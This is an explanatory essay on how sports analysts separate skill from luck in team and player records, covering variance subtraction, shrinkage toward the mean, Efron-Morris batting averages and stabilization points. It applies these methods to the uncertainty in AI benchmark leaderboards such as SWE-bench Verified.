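# Sports analytics methods for separating luck from skill, applied to AI evaluation

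## Skill, circumstance and luck in a recorded score

Sports analytics uses statistics to study athletes, teams and games. One of its standing problems is that a win-loss record depends on how good the team is, where and against whom it has played, and chance. Analysts in baseball, basketball and other sports have developed methods for separating these factors, mostly to predict what a team or player will do next. People who evaluate artificial intelligence have a similar problem when they rank AI models by their scores on standard tests.

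On 23 April 2025 the New York Yankees and the Detroit Tigers had each won 15 games and lost 10. A team that kept up that pace would win 97 games in a 162-game season. According to The Baseball Cube, a statistics site, the Yankees finished with 94 wins and the Tigers with 87. The New York Mets had the best record in the major leagues that day, 18-7, then lost more than half of their remaining games and finished 83-79. The Milwaukee Brewers went from 13-12 to 97-65, the best final record in the major leagues.

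The AI case comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which ranks AI models by how many of 500 software repair tasks they complete. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.0%, three tasks ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4%. Further down, six entries scored between 78.0% and 78.8%, a range of four tasks.

Readers of a sports table or an AI leaderboard want to know how much of a competitor's record would repeat if the same competitor were measured again. Baseball analysts face this question every April. Paine, in *How to Predict MLB Records From Early Results*, describes a gap between a team's observed performance and its actual talent. The fewer games a team has played, the harder it is to estimate the size of that gap. Analysts usually respond with shrinkage, which moves the team's record partway toward the league average.

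### What an AI evaluation consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to the SWE-bench project, human annotators reviewed all 500 to check that the descriptions were clear and the tasks solvable. For each task, the model gets the code and the problem report and has to write a patch, which is a change to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs a set of tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the model gets credit only if the patch makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

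A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a benchmark. A run is one pass through the benchmark, and Anthropic calls one attempt at one task a "trial". Because a language model generates text partly at random, it may solve a task in one run and fail it in another.

A language model takes in text and puts out text. To repair a program, it has to open files, run commands and look at the results, so it needs other software to pass on its commands, return the output, keep track of what has happened and decide when to stop. That software is the scaffold, also called a harness. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the scaffold and the model together. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) goes further and treats a leaderboard row as a whole configuration: model, scaffold, tools, prompts, stopping rule, grading method and budget.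 Vals AI gives nearly every model on its list the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. The SWE-bench project keeps a separate "Bash Only" list for comparing models, while its main leaderboard accepts systems of any construction.

### The three parts

Most of the methods in both fields start from some version of this equation:

observed score = true skill + circumstance + luck

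The observed score is the recorded result. True skill is the score the competitor would average over endless trials under stated conditions. Circumstance is the shift in score caused by a lasting or identifiable condition other than the competitor, such as the ballpark or the scaffold. Luck is the part of the score that would not repeat if the same competitor tried again under the same conditions, and it averages out to zero over many repetitions.

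Circumstance and luck can be hard to tell apart. On that day in April the Mets had won 12 of 13 games at home and 6 of 12 away. Playing at home is a circumstance, and in most sports it helps. But nobody would expect a team to keep winning 12 of every 13 home games, so part of the home record was probably luck too.

A model's "true skill" has a meaning only under stated conditions, which include how many attempts the model gets. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Huang found that scores were 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points higher when a success in any one of four attempts counted than when the model had a single attempt. The two scores measure the model's skill under different rules, so an evaluator has to say which rule applies.

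The equation is older than either field's use of it. Connerly, in *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory*, takes a two-part version, outcome = skill + luck, from Michael Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation*. Educational testers have used the same two-part model since the early twentieth century under the name classical test theory. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, write it as φ = θ + ε, where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε an error that averages zero and has no correlation with θ. They think most AI benchmarks rest on this model without saying so, and that AI systems violate it. Rewording a question, changing a setting or altering the surrounding instructions can move a model's score systematically, and a systematic shift does not average out the way an error does. So they extend the equation:

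φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here s is the effect of the wording, r the effect of the settings and g the effect of the context. Their sum is the circumstance term in the three-part equation.

### How far chance alone moves a score

Variance measures how spread out scores are by averaging their squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the scores. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores one competitor would get if it repeated the whole season or benchmark many times and only luck changed.

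For wins and losses, or right and wrong answers, the standard error has a simple formula. Suppose a team wins each game with probability p, and write a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average is p. A result lies 1 − p above it with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so the variance of one game is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Over n independent games the variances add up to np(1 − p). Turning the total into a proportion means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n². That leaves

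variance = p(1 − p)/n, standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 25 games at p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, so a 15-10 start is exactly one standard error above an even record. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would start 15-10 or better about 21% of the time. In a league of 30 such teams, about six would do so by chance.

For 500 tasks at p = 0.78 the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/500), about 1.9 points. The six entries on the Vals AI list between 78.0% and 78.8% all fit inside half of that. The numerator shrinks near the top of the scale, so at 97% the standard error is only about 0.8 points, but this is still more than Claude Opus 5's lead of 0.6. (A proper test of that lead would go through the tasks one by one, since both models attempted the same ones.)

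The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many games. Over a full baseball season it is still 3.9 points, or more than six wins. Small samples can give misleading results. Vals AI sorts the 500 tasks by how long they take, and only three take more than four hours. Mistral Large 3 solved one of those three and DeepSeek V4 solved none, although DeepSeek V4 scored 77.4% on the whole benchmark and Mistral Large 3 scored 41.4%.

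*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated AI evaluations often vary more than the formula predicts, especially when the models work as agents. One possible reason is that trials are not independent, because a fault in the computing environment can spoil many tasks at once.

Variance is also what makes it possible to split a table of records into parts. If skill and luck are independent, their variances add, so an analyst who can calculate the variance due to luck can subtract it from the variance of the observed scores. Circumstance makes this harder, because it tends to go along with skill:

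Var(observed) = Var(skill) + Var(circumstance) + 2 Cov(skill, circumstance) + Var(luck)

The covariance term is positive when better competitors get better conditions. Basketball coaches choose who plays and with whom, and *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) notes that some players rarely appear apart. An AI company may likewise design a scaffold to suit its own model. Adding more games or tasks will not separate the competitor's effect from that of the conditions. That requires changing the conditions while keeping the competitor the same.

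### Luck depends on the purpose

A model might always solve the same 390 of the 500 tasks and always fail the other 110, so that every run gives 78.0%. The standard error of 1.9 points would then be wrong for someone who cares only about those 500 tasks, because the score contains no luck. It would be about right for someone who wants to know how the model does on software problems in general, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a different score.

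NIST, the US standards agency, estimates these two quantities separately in its report AI 800-3. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) draws a related distinction between prediction noise, which comes from a model answering differently on different runs, and question noise, which comes from sampling the questions.

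How to weight the tasks is another such choice. On the official SWE-bench leaderboard, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus solved 79.2% of tasks and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8%. The tasks come from 12 software projects in uneven numbers. When Huang gave each project equal weight, the scores became 76.8% and 78.0%, which reversed the order. The uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so neither order is secure. Huang could not separate 39 of the 45 pairs in the top ten under a rule that required a gap of at least 2 points and an interval that excluded zero.

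The purposes of an evaluation conflict most over how to treat scaffolds. On the Vals AI list, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6%, 76.4% or 76.2% depending on which of three scaffolds it runs in. A company planning to buy GPT 5.5 with one of these scaffolds should want that scaffold's effect left in the score, since it will get the same effect in daily use. A researcher asking whether GPT 5.5 is a better model than its rivals has to treat the effect as error. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* makes the same distinction for players, separating a measure of what a player contributed last season, a forecast for the same team, and an estimate of skill that would carry over to another team. Analysts need to validate each one differently.

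### Where the comparison fits and where it is loose

| In sport | In AI evaluation | What they have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | Model | The competitor whose skill is in question |
| Game | Question or task | One trial, usually won or lost |
| Season | Benchmark | The set of trials behind the score |
| Teammates | Scaffold | Help that the competitor did not supply |
| Ballpark | Computing environment | The place where the trial happens |
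| Schedule of opponents | Choice of benchmarks | How hard the trials were |

Computing environments matter in AI evaluation, as the ballpark row suggests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on Epoch's machines. Some need network access, for example.

The analogy with baseball is imperfect in three ways. One is that a season happens only once, whereas an evaluator can rerun a model as often as the budget allows. Another run of Claude Opus 5 would cost about $645 at Vals AI's figure of $1.29 per task, and another run of DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $50. AI evaluators can therefore observe the variation between runs directly, while baseball analysts have to infer it, although reruns don't add new questions.

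AI evaluators can give rival models the same questions, whereas no two baseball teams play the same schedule of games. This is a large advantage, but evaluators have not always used it. Epoch AI notes that the published result for GPT-5 used 477 of the benchmark's tasks, while the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 489.

A released version of a model does not change, so an evaluator can in principle pool its results from different months. In baseball, pitchers get hurt and teams trade players in July, so a record from April describes a somewhat different team from the one playing in September. The testing conditions are less stable than the model itself. SWE-bench's developers have repaired faulty tasks over the years, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the best ones now solve nearly all of its tasks.

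### What AI evaluators have borrowed from sport

AI evaluators have borrowed rating systems from sports, and little else that is easy to document. Elo ratings come from chess. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was a surprise. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers to the same prompt, uses a closely related system, according to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), and evaluators of competitive programming have placed models on the same Elo scale as human contestants. *DR-Arena* (2026), an evaluation of AI research assistants, cites competitive gaming for its use of Elo and also borrows the Swiss tournament format, in which each entrant meets a few opponents of similar rank. With 16 entrants, each would play 4 matches instead of the 15 needed to meet every opponent.

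Rating systems such as Elo are useful when competitors have faced different opponents, but they may add nothing when every model has answered every question. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares dozens of ranking methods. On one mathematics contest, the plain average of correct answers agreed with the other methods more closely than either Elo or TrueSkill (a system built for online games) did.

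Most of the other tools reached AI through general statistics and educational testing. Jo and Wilson trace one of them, item response theory, to the testing of humans. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. AI evaluators do not seem to have adopted the tools that sports analysts invented, such as wins above replacement, which counts the wins a player adds over a readily available substitute, and plus-minus, a team's scoring margin while a given player is in the game. The table above therefore shows parallels between the two fields, and AI evaluators mostly came to their methods independently of sports analytics.

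## Evidence from completed seasons: how much of a sports record is luck

Baseball analysts cannot rerun a season, but they can calculate how much teams' records would differ by luck alone and compare that with how much they actually differ.

### Subtracting luck from the spread

Write X for a team's observed winning percentage, T for its true skill and L for its luck, so that X = T + L. If good teams are no luckier than bad ones,

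Var(T) = Var(X) − Var(L).

The standings give Var(X), and the formula p(1 − p)/n gives Var(L). The baseball analyst Tom Tango has long recommended subtracting the second from the first. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*, a post on a statistics blog, reprints his method and a proof by another analyst, Phil Birnbaum.

The baseball figures cover every major league team that played at least 160 games in a season up to 2009. Their winning percentages had a standard deviation of 0.070, or about 11 wins in a 162-game season. Luck alone would give 0.039, the standard error for a full season. Subtracting the variances,

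0.00490 − 0.00154 = 0.00336,

and the square root of that is 0.058, or about nine wins. Skill therefore accounts for 69% of the variance in a full season's records and luck for 31%.

"Skill" here means everything except luck. The 0.058 therefore includes the effects of an easy schedule or a ballpark that suits the home team, because the subtraction removes only the part that the coin-flip formula predicts.

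### Shrinking a single record

A team near the top of the standings has probably had good luck as well as skill. The best straight-line prediction of T from X has a slope of Cov(T, X)/Var(X). Since X = T + L and L has no correlation with T, Cov(T, X) is just Var(T). The slope is therefore Var(T)/Var(X), which is the reliability. With m for the league average,

estimate = m + reliability × (X − m).

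Now write t² for Var(T) and 0.25/n for Var(L). Then

reliability = t²/(t² + 0.25/n) = n/(n + k), where k = 0.25/t².

For baseball, k = 0.25/0.00336, or about 74. Luck and skill contribute equally to a record of 74 games, because 0.25/74 equals t². Putting the reliability back into the estimate gives

estimate = (nX + km)/(n + k).

Here nX is the number of games the team has won, and km is the number an average team would win in k games. Shrinking a record therefore amounts to adding 74 average games to it, 37 wins and 37 losses. A team that starts 15-10 gets

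(15 + 37)/(25 + 74) = 52/99 = 0.525,

and not 0.600. After 25 games the reliability is only 0.25, so three quarters of the team's lead over .500 disappears. A team that finishes 100-62 keeps much more of its lead and comes out at 0.581, or 94 wins. Birnbaum had expected a team with 8 games behind it to need fewer added games than a team with 162, but n cancels out of k, so the same 74 works for both. FanGraphs' *Elo vs. Regression to the Mean* rounds the constant to 70 and puts the 15-10 team at 0.526.

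Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. *Regression to the Mean*, a set of lecture notes on sports statistics, starts from what an analyst knows about an athlete before seeing any results, which is how talent varies across the league. This is the prior distribution, and for a baseball team it has a mean of 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.058. The team's record is a second estimate, with variance 0.25/n. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule averages the two estimates and weights each by the inverse of its variance:

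estimate = [(n/0.25)X + (1/t²)m] / [n/0.25 + 1/t²].

Multiplying top and bottom by 0.25 turns this into (nX + km)/(n + k). Statisticians call the procedure empirical Bayes when the prior comes from the same league's data. According to a reader's comment under the blog post, insurance actuaries use the same n/(n + k) weight to decide how much to trust one customer's claims history.

The Bayesian version also gives the estimate's uncertainty. The variance is 1/(n/0.25 + 1/t²), which for 25 games gives a standard deviation of 0.050, so the 15-10 team could easily be a .475 team or a .575 team.

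For the four teams of April 2025, the formula would have forecast 87 wins for both the Yankees and the Tigers, who finished with 94 and 87. It would have forecast 94 for the Mets, who won 83, and 82 for the Brewers, who won 97. A typical miss is about nine wins, which reflects both uncertainty about skill and luck in the remaining 137 games. The Brewers' miss of 15 is large, but they had the best final record of 30 teams, and a team that finishes first has usually beaten its forecast.

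Players need one more step because they have different numbers of attempts, so luck affects their records by different amounts. Cauchois (2019), in *Regression to the mean*, takes each player's squared distance from the average and subtracts that player's own luck variance. Each result is a rough estimate of t², and Cauchois averages them, giving more weight to players with more attempts. The ideal weights depend on t², so the calculation starts with a guess for t² and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

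### A test on batting averages

The best-known test of shrinkage in sport is in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). Efron and Morris took 18 major league hitters who each had 45 at-bats at the start of the 1970 season, and used only those at-bats to predict each player's batting average (hits per at-bat) over the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh because they wanted one exceptional hitter as a hard case. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

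Efron and Morris rescaled the averages so that luck had a variance of 1 for every player. If all 18 players had been equally good, the squared distances from the group's mean would have added up to about 17. They added up to 19, so luck could account for nearly all of the differences. The method kept 21% of each player's distance from the mean.

On that scale, predicting that each player would go on as he had started gave a total squared error of 17.56. The shrunken estimates reduced this by 71%, to 5.01, and were closer for 15 of the 18 players. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that such methods would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice.

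Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He had started at .400, and the method predicted .290, but he hit .346. The theorem behind the method, which Charles Stein and Willard James proved in 1961, guarantees a lower expected total error when there are at least three quantities to estimate, but not a lower error for any particular one. Efron and Morris also tried a version that capped how far any estimate could move. One cap raised Clemente's estimate to .334 and reduced the total error further, but a tighter cap made the total error worse.

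Eighteen players are a small sample. Efron and Morris also treated the rest of the season as the players' true ability, although it contains luck too. They point out that allowing for this luck would have favored shrinkage even more, since it adds the same error to both totals.

### Comparing leagues

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, applied variance subtraction to 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, soccer and handball, from 198 leagues in 84 countries. They used only leagues in which every team plays every other at least twice. Their coefficient is

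φ = (s² − σ²)/s²,

where s² is the variance of the teams' final points and σ² is the variance that equally skilled teams would have produced. This is the reliability again. Their version of σ² allows for draws and for the advantage of playing at home. They also simulated each season with equally skilled teams, to see how far φ would stray from zero by chance.

Every basketball season and more than 99% of volleyball seasons had a φ too high for luck alone, but 18% of handball seasons and 7% of soccer seasons fell within the range luck could produce. Aoki and colleagues attribute this to scoring, since a soccer match averages fewer than three goals and one lucky shot can decide it. Among the big soccer leagues, φ was about 0.80 in Spain, 0.77 in England and 0.63 in Brazil. A season inside the luck range may still have had better and worse teams, because a small league gives the test little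 data.

They then removed teams one at a time, always the one furthest from the average, until the remaining teams' results looked random. In the Spanish league, this meant removing about three of the 20 teams, nearly always including Real Madrid and Barcelona. The result probably overstates the role of luck among the remaining teams, because removing the most extreme team narrows the spread of any table, even one produced entirely by luck.

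Win-loss records are a crude measure of strength because each game has only one result. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) instead used betting odds from about 55,000 games in the four major North American leagues between 2006 and 2016. For example, odds of −127 on the Chicago Cubs mean that a bettor stakes $127 to win $100, and odds of +117 on their opponents, the Arizona Diamondbacks, mean that a bettor stakes $100 to win $117. To break even, a bettor needs the Cubs to win 127/227 = 55.9% of the time, or the Diamondbacks to win 100/217 = 46.1% of the time. These add up to 102% because the bookmaker takes a margin. Dividing 55.9% by 1.02 removes the margin and gives the Cubs a 54.8% chance of winning.

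Lopez and colleagues grouped games by these probabilities and found that teams won about as often as the odds implied. They then fitted the model

log(p/(1 − p)) = strength of home team − strength of visitor + home advantage + error,

and let each team's strength change from week to week and from season to season. Statisticians call this a state-space model. On a neutral field, the better of two randomly chosen teams had a median chance of winning of 67% in the NBA (basketball), 64% in the NFL (football), 57% in the NHL (hockey) and 56% in major league baseball. These strengths are the betting market's opinion, but early in a season they predicted a team's later results better than its own record did.

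A third approach splits the season in half. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018), an MIT study, examined fantasy sports, in which people pick imaginary teams of real athletes and score points from what the athletes do. The fantasy sports company FanDuel provided data and part of the funding. It had an interest in the result because the legal status of paid contests often depends on whether skill or chance decides them.

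Getty and colleagues plotted each person's share of wins in the first half of the season against the share in the second half. If skill decides the contests, the points lie along the diagonal, and if luck does, they form a round cloud. Their measure is R* = 1 − B/A, where A is the variance along the diagonal and B the variance across it. Suppose everyone plays the same number of contests. Let V be the variance of a half-season record and C the covariance between the halves. Then A = V + C and B = V − C, so

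R* = 2C/(V + C).

Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so C is the variance of skill. The variance of the full-season record is (V + C)/2. R* is therefore the reliability of a full season, and this time the analyst did not have to calculate luck from a formula.

People tended to quit after a run of losses, so Getty and colleagues dropped each player's last five contests. In the remaining data, the least active 90% of players won 48% of the time and the most active handful won 61%. R* passed 0.5 at around 5 contests per player in fantasy basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey. Among the professional leagues, R* placed basketball near the skill end and hockey nearest to luck. It also placed football high in skill despite the 16-game season, and the researchers had no explanation for this result.

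### One game or a whole season

Football's rank among sports by luck depends heavily on whether luck is measured over one game or a season. Michael Mauboussin's measure in *The Success Equation* is Var(L)/Var(X) for a season, which equals k/(n + k). It falls as the number of games, n, grows, so a sport can look less lucky because its teams play more often. In *Ludometrics*, Gilbert and Wells (2018) measure luck in a single game. They assume that a team's performance varies around its skill with a variance of 1, and that the team with the higher performance wins. If skill has variance σ² across the league, the share of luck is 1/(1 + σ²).

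The estimated luck share in 2017 was 0.62 for the NFL, 0.74 for the NBA and 0.86 for the NHL. Baseball's was 0.90 in 2016. The NFL and NBA can't be ranked with confidence because their order changed between seasons, but luck clearly mattered less in both than in hockey and baseball. Mauboussin, by contrast, had placed football among the sports where luck matters more.

This table uses Lopez and colleagues' estimates to show both views. The values in the last two columns are approximate, calculated by converting the estimated spread of team strengths into winning percentages and then applying the formulas for k and n/(n + k).

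| League | Games in a season | Chance that the better team wins one game | k | Reliability of a season's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball (MLB) | 162 | 56% | about 120 | 0.57 |
| Hockey (NHL) | 82 | 57% | about 70 | 0.55 |
| Football (NFL) | 16 | 64% | about 15 | 0.52 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 82 | 67% | about 11 | 0.88 |

One football game provides about as much information about the teams as eight baseball games, but the baseball season is ten times as long, so season records in the two sports are similarly reliable. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) found nearly the same pattern using a different method, calculating the chance that the strongest team would finish with the best record. That chance was 0.31 in baseball, 0.32 in hockey, 0.30 in football and 0.45 in basketball.

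Economists who study competitive balance have the same difficulty with their usual measure, Noll-Scully, which is the observed standard deviation divided by the one that luck alone would produce. For baseball that is 0.070/0.039, or 1.8. The measure equals √(1 + n/k), so it rises with the number of games, n. Lopez and colleagues argue that this is why it makes baseball look less balanced than football, even though baseball teams are much closer in strength.

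The table's k for baseball is well above Tango's 74. His data go back much further, to years when the spread between teams may have been wider. Bettors may also see smaller differences between teams than the standings show. The choice of k makes only a small difference here. With k = 120, the 15-10 team comes out at 0.517 instead of 0.525, a difference of about one win over the rest of the season.

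### The paradox of skill

How much luck affects a result depends on how closely matched the players are. Getty and colleagues give the example of a professional golfer, who will almost certainly beat a novice. Luck matters much more when two professionals or two novices play each other. Mauboussin's "paradox of skill" is that luck determines more of the ranking as competitors become more alike in skill, even if they are all excellent.

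Suppose every baseball team improved but the standard deviation of skill fell by half, from 0.058 to 0.029. The luck in 162 games would stay the same, and by the formula k would quadruple to about 300. The reliability of a full season would drop from 0.69 to 0.35, so the standings would be a worse guide to which team was best.

Gilbert and Wells therefore insist that a luck figure depends on the population of players as well as the game. Their estimate for games between leading chess players is 0.64, close to the NFL's. The estimate is this high because the players in their data were similar in strength, whereas a grandmaster would beat a beginner every time. Of the games in their data, 44% were draws.

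Similarly, the AI models at the top of a leaderboard may all be far better than those of a year earlier, but luck could still decide which ranks first.

### Dependent games and uneven schedules

The formula for luck treats each game as an independent toss of a fair coin. No team has exactly a 50% chance in every game, but this changes the variance little. A .600 team has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per game, which is 96% of the 0.25 for a fair coin. Home advantage matters even less, since a team that wins 54% of its home games and 46% of its away games has a variance of 0.248 per game.

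Games that depend on each other are a bigger problem. If an injury makes a team lose more often for a month, its record will vary more than the formula predicts, and the subtraction will overstate skill. Dependence can also make records vary less than the formula predicts. In the Algerian soccer league's 2014-15 season, Aoki and colleagues found a φ of −1.93, which means that the teams' points varied only about a third as much as they should have from luck alone. With four rounds to go, all 16 teams could still win the title. Something must have kept the teams' points close together, and Aoki and colleagues mention collusion as one possibility for such cases. The season was also unusual because fans killed a player with an object thrown from the stands, and the federation suspended play.

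Schedules create differences in teams' records that don't reflect skill. North American teams play opponents in their own division more often than they play other teams. The NFL also schedules some games between teams that finished high in their divisions, which pulls their records toward .500. Gilbert and Wells object to Mauboussin's method because a team that happens to meet strong opponents will look weaker than it is. Models like theirs and the one by Lopez and colleagues estimate the strength of a team and its opponents together.

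Some venues help their teams more than others. Lopez and colleagues estimate that an average NBA team beats an equal opponent 62.0% of the time at home, compared with 66.1% for Denver, perhaps because its players are used to the altitude. The difference adds about 1.7 wins over 41 home games. This advantage persists from year to year, so neither variance subtraction nor a comparison of half-seasons would separate it from skill.

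### Changing talent

Teams also get better and worse between seasons. Lopez and colleagues found that about 62% of a baseball team's distance from the average carried over to the next season, as did 62% in the NBA, 69% in the NFL and 54% in the NHL. One likely cause is the draft, which lets weak teams choose first among new players. These changes add to regression to the mean, which would happen even if no team changed. A baseball team that finishes 100-62 has an estimated skill of 0.581. If 62% of its lead over the average carries over, the forecast for next year is about 0.550, or 89 wins.

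Talent changes within a season too. FanGraphs' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* models this with an imaginary league of 11 hitters whose true on-base percentages (how often they reach base) run from .300 to .350. Each hitter's talent changes at random every day, with a standard deviation of .001. If nothing offset these changes, the variance of talent would grow from 0.000275 to about 0.000375 in 100 days. Real leagues do not spread out like this, so players at the extremes must tend to move back toward the average.

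Because of that drift, players' average talent over 100 days varies less than their talent on any one day. In the simulated league, the variance of the 100-day average is 0.000257. The smaller variance raises k from about 800 plate appearances to 850. If a player's talent on two days i days apart has a correlation of rⁱ, the variance of the 100-day average is the one-day variance times the mean of rⁱ over all pairs of days. FanGraphs estimates r at about 0.999 for real hitters, so the effect over a season is modest.

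Old results also become less informative as talent changes, so forecasters usually give recent games more weight. In one scheme that FanGraphs describes, each game counts for 138/139 as much as the one after it, so a game from 100 games ago has about half the weight of the latest. However long a team has been playing, the weights never add up to more than 139 games, so the estimate keeps shifting with recent results. This is useful if the team is changing, but if it is not, the forecaster is discounting good evidence.

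### Which average to shrink toward

Shrinkage also requires a group whose average the estimates move toward, and fans have often objected to this. *Tango's 11 points to think about* (TangoTiger, 2004) explained why players should be regressed toward the mean. One reader complained that the method would always lower the estimate for Barry Bonds, one of the greatest hitters in history, and raise the estimate for Rey Ordonez, a weak-hitting shortstop. Why should other players' results affect the estimate for Bonds?

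An estimate of a player's skill needs little adjustment toward the mean once he has a long record. TangoTiger calculated that the estimate for a hitter with 1,800 plate appearances should move only 10% of the way to the mean. If he had been 50 runs a year better than average, the estimate would be 45. Regression to the mean also describes only averages. More players with very good records have had good luck than bad, but a particular one may have been unlucky.

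The reader's stronger point was that an analyst need not compare Bonds with every major leaguer. Another contributor suggested comparing him with big left-handed power hitters. A narrower group can change the estimate a lot. If an analyst had good reason to place the 15-10 Yankees among teams that average 0.550, with the same spread as the whole league, the estimate would rise from 0.525 to 0.563. But a narrow group has fewer members, so its average and spread are harder to measure, and an analyst who chooses the group after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

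Contributors to the same discussion also disagreed about the shape of the talent distribution. The formula matches a full Bayesian calculation only if talent is roughly normally distributed. One contributor argued that major leaguers are the upper tail of everyone who plays baseball, with many ordinary players and a few great ones. TangoTiger replied that the distribution is close to normal when players are weighted by playing time. If the tail is long, the formula will shrink the estimates for the very best players too far, as it did with Clemente.

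## Evidence from repeated measurement in sports: which statistics are reliable

The coin-flip formula suits win-loss records because every game is one trial with two outcomes. Many sports statistics, such as a basketball player's plus-minus, have no simple formula for luck. Analysts can still estimate the luck by measuring each player twice and seeing how well the two measurements agree.

### Splitting a record in half

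In 2007, Russell Carleton measured the reliability of baseball hitters' statistics to find out how many plate appearances a hitter needs before his statistics are worth including in a study. He used a method from test design that he had learned in graduate school. As he explains at Baseball Prospectus, he separated each hitter's odd-numbered plate appearances from the even-numbered ones and calculated the correlation between the two halves across all hitters. A correlation of 1 would mean that hitters' results in one half perfectly predicted how they compared in the other, and 0 would mean that the results had no predictive value.

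As with the half-seasons of fantasy sports, the covariance of the halves is Var(T), the variance of skill. Their correlation is therefore

r = Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(L)),

where Var(L) is the variance of luck in one half. This is the reliability of half a record. The whole record has twice as many trials and therefore half the luck variance, so its reliability is

Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(L)/2) = 2r/(1 + r).

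Educational testers call this the Spearman-Brown formula. Getty and colleagues' R* is the same thing, with r = C/V.

Leaving out the Spearman-Brown correction can make a statistic look less consistent within a season than between seasons. Broermann, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *H-VAEP and H-xT*, studied three seasons of German professional handball. Players' shooting accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 between random halves of a season and 0.74 between consecutive seasons. The first correlation is lower partly because half a season has only half as many shots. The correction raises it to 0.66, which closes about two thirds of the gap.

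Odd and even is only one way to split a record, and other splits give slightly different answers. Pemstein and Dolinar, in *A New Way to Look at Sample Size*, used Cronbach's alpha, which averages the reliabilities from every possible split. For yes-or-no results there is a shortcut called Kuder-Richardson 21. If each player has K trials, and the players' totals have mean M and variance s²,

KR-21 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − M(K − M)/(Ks²)].

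If p is the average success rate, M(K − M)/K equals Kp(1 − p), the coin-flip variance of K trials, so KR-21 is variance subtraction again with a small correction. FanGraphs' *Randomness, Stabilization, & Regression* compared the methods on hitters' 2012 on-base percentages. Split halves with the Spearman-Brown correction, KR-21 and direct variance subtraction all gave a reliability of 0.5 at around 300 plate appearances.

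### The stabilization point

Baseball analysts define a statistic's stabilization point as the sample size at which its reliability reaches one half. It equals the k in the shrinkage formula, because n/(n + k) is one half when n = k.

Suppose that NBA players make 36% of their three-point shots on average and that their true skill has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. (These figures are illustrative.) Over 300 attempts luck has a variance of 0.36 × 0.64/300 = 0.000768, and skill has a variance of 0.025² = 0.000625. Then

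reliability = 0.000625/(0.000625 + 0.000768) = 0.45

k = 0.36 × 0.64/0.000625 = 369 attempts.

The table follows a player who keeps making 42% of his shots.

| Attempts | Standard deviation of luck (points) | Reliability | Estimate of his true skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.21 | 37.3% |
| 300 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 38.7% |
| 369 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 39.0% |
| 750 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 41.1% |

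At the stabilization point, luck still accounts for as much of the spread between players as skill does, so half of a player's lead over the average should be discounted. Fans often assume that luck stops mattering after this point. Pemstein and Dolinar drew reliability curves for baseball statistics that rise smoothly, with no jump at the stabilization point, and concluded that no statistic becomes stable at a single sample size.

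Published stabilization points are hard to compare because analysts use different thresholds. Some use a correlation of 0.7 between two halves of a player's record. Carleton chose 0.7 because its square is about 0.5, so each half explains about 50% of the variance in the other. Tom Tango and the analyst Kincaid objected that both halves contain luck. Skill makes up 50% of the variance when the correlation is 0.5, and 70% when it is 0.7. FanSided's *How Long Does It Take For Three Point Shooting To Stabilize?* (2014) found that three-point percentage reached 0.7 after about 750 attempts and described it as half skill and half noise at that point. If 750 is the full sample, skill makes up half the variance at 750 × 0.3/0.7, or about 320 attempts.

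Squaring a correlation can also make skill look smaller than it is. According to The Power Rank (2020), a sports prediction site, a player's three-point percentage in one season explains 14.5% of the variance in the next season's percentage. The correlation between seasons is the square root of 0.145, or 0.38. If players' skills stayed the same and they took similar numbers of shots each year, skill would account for about 38% of the variance between players in a single season.

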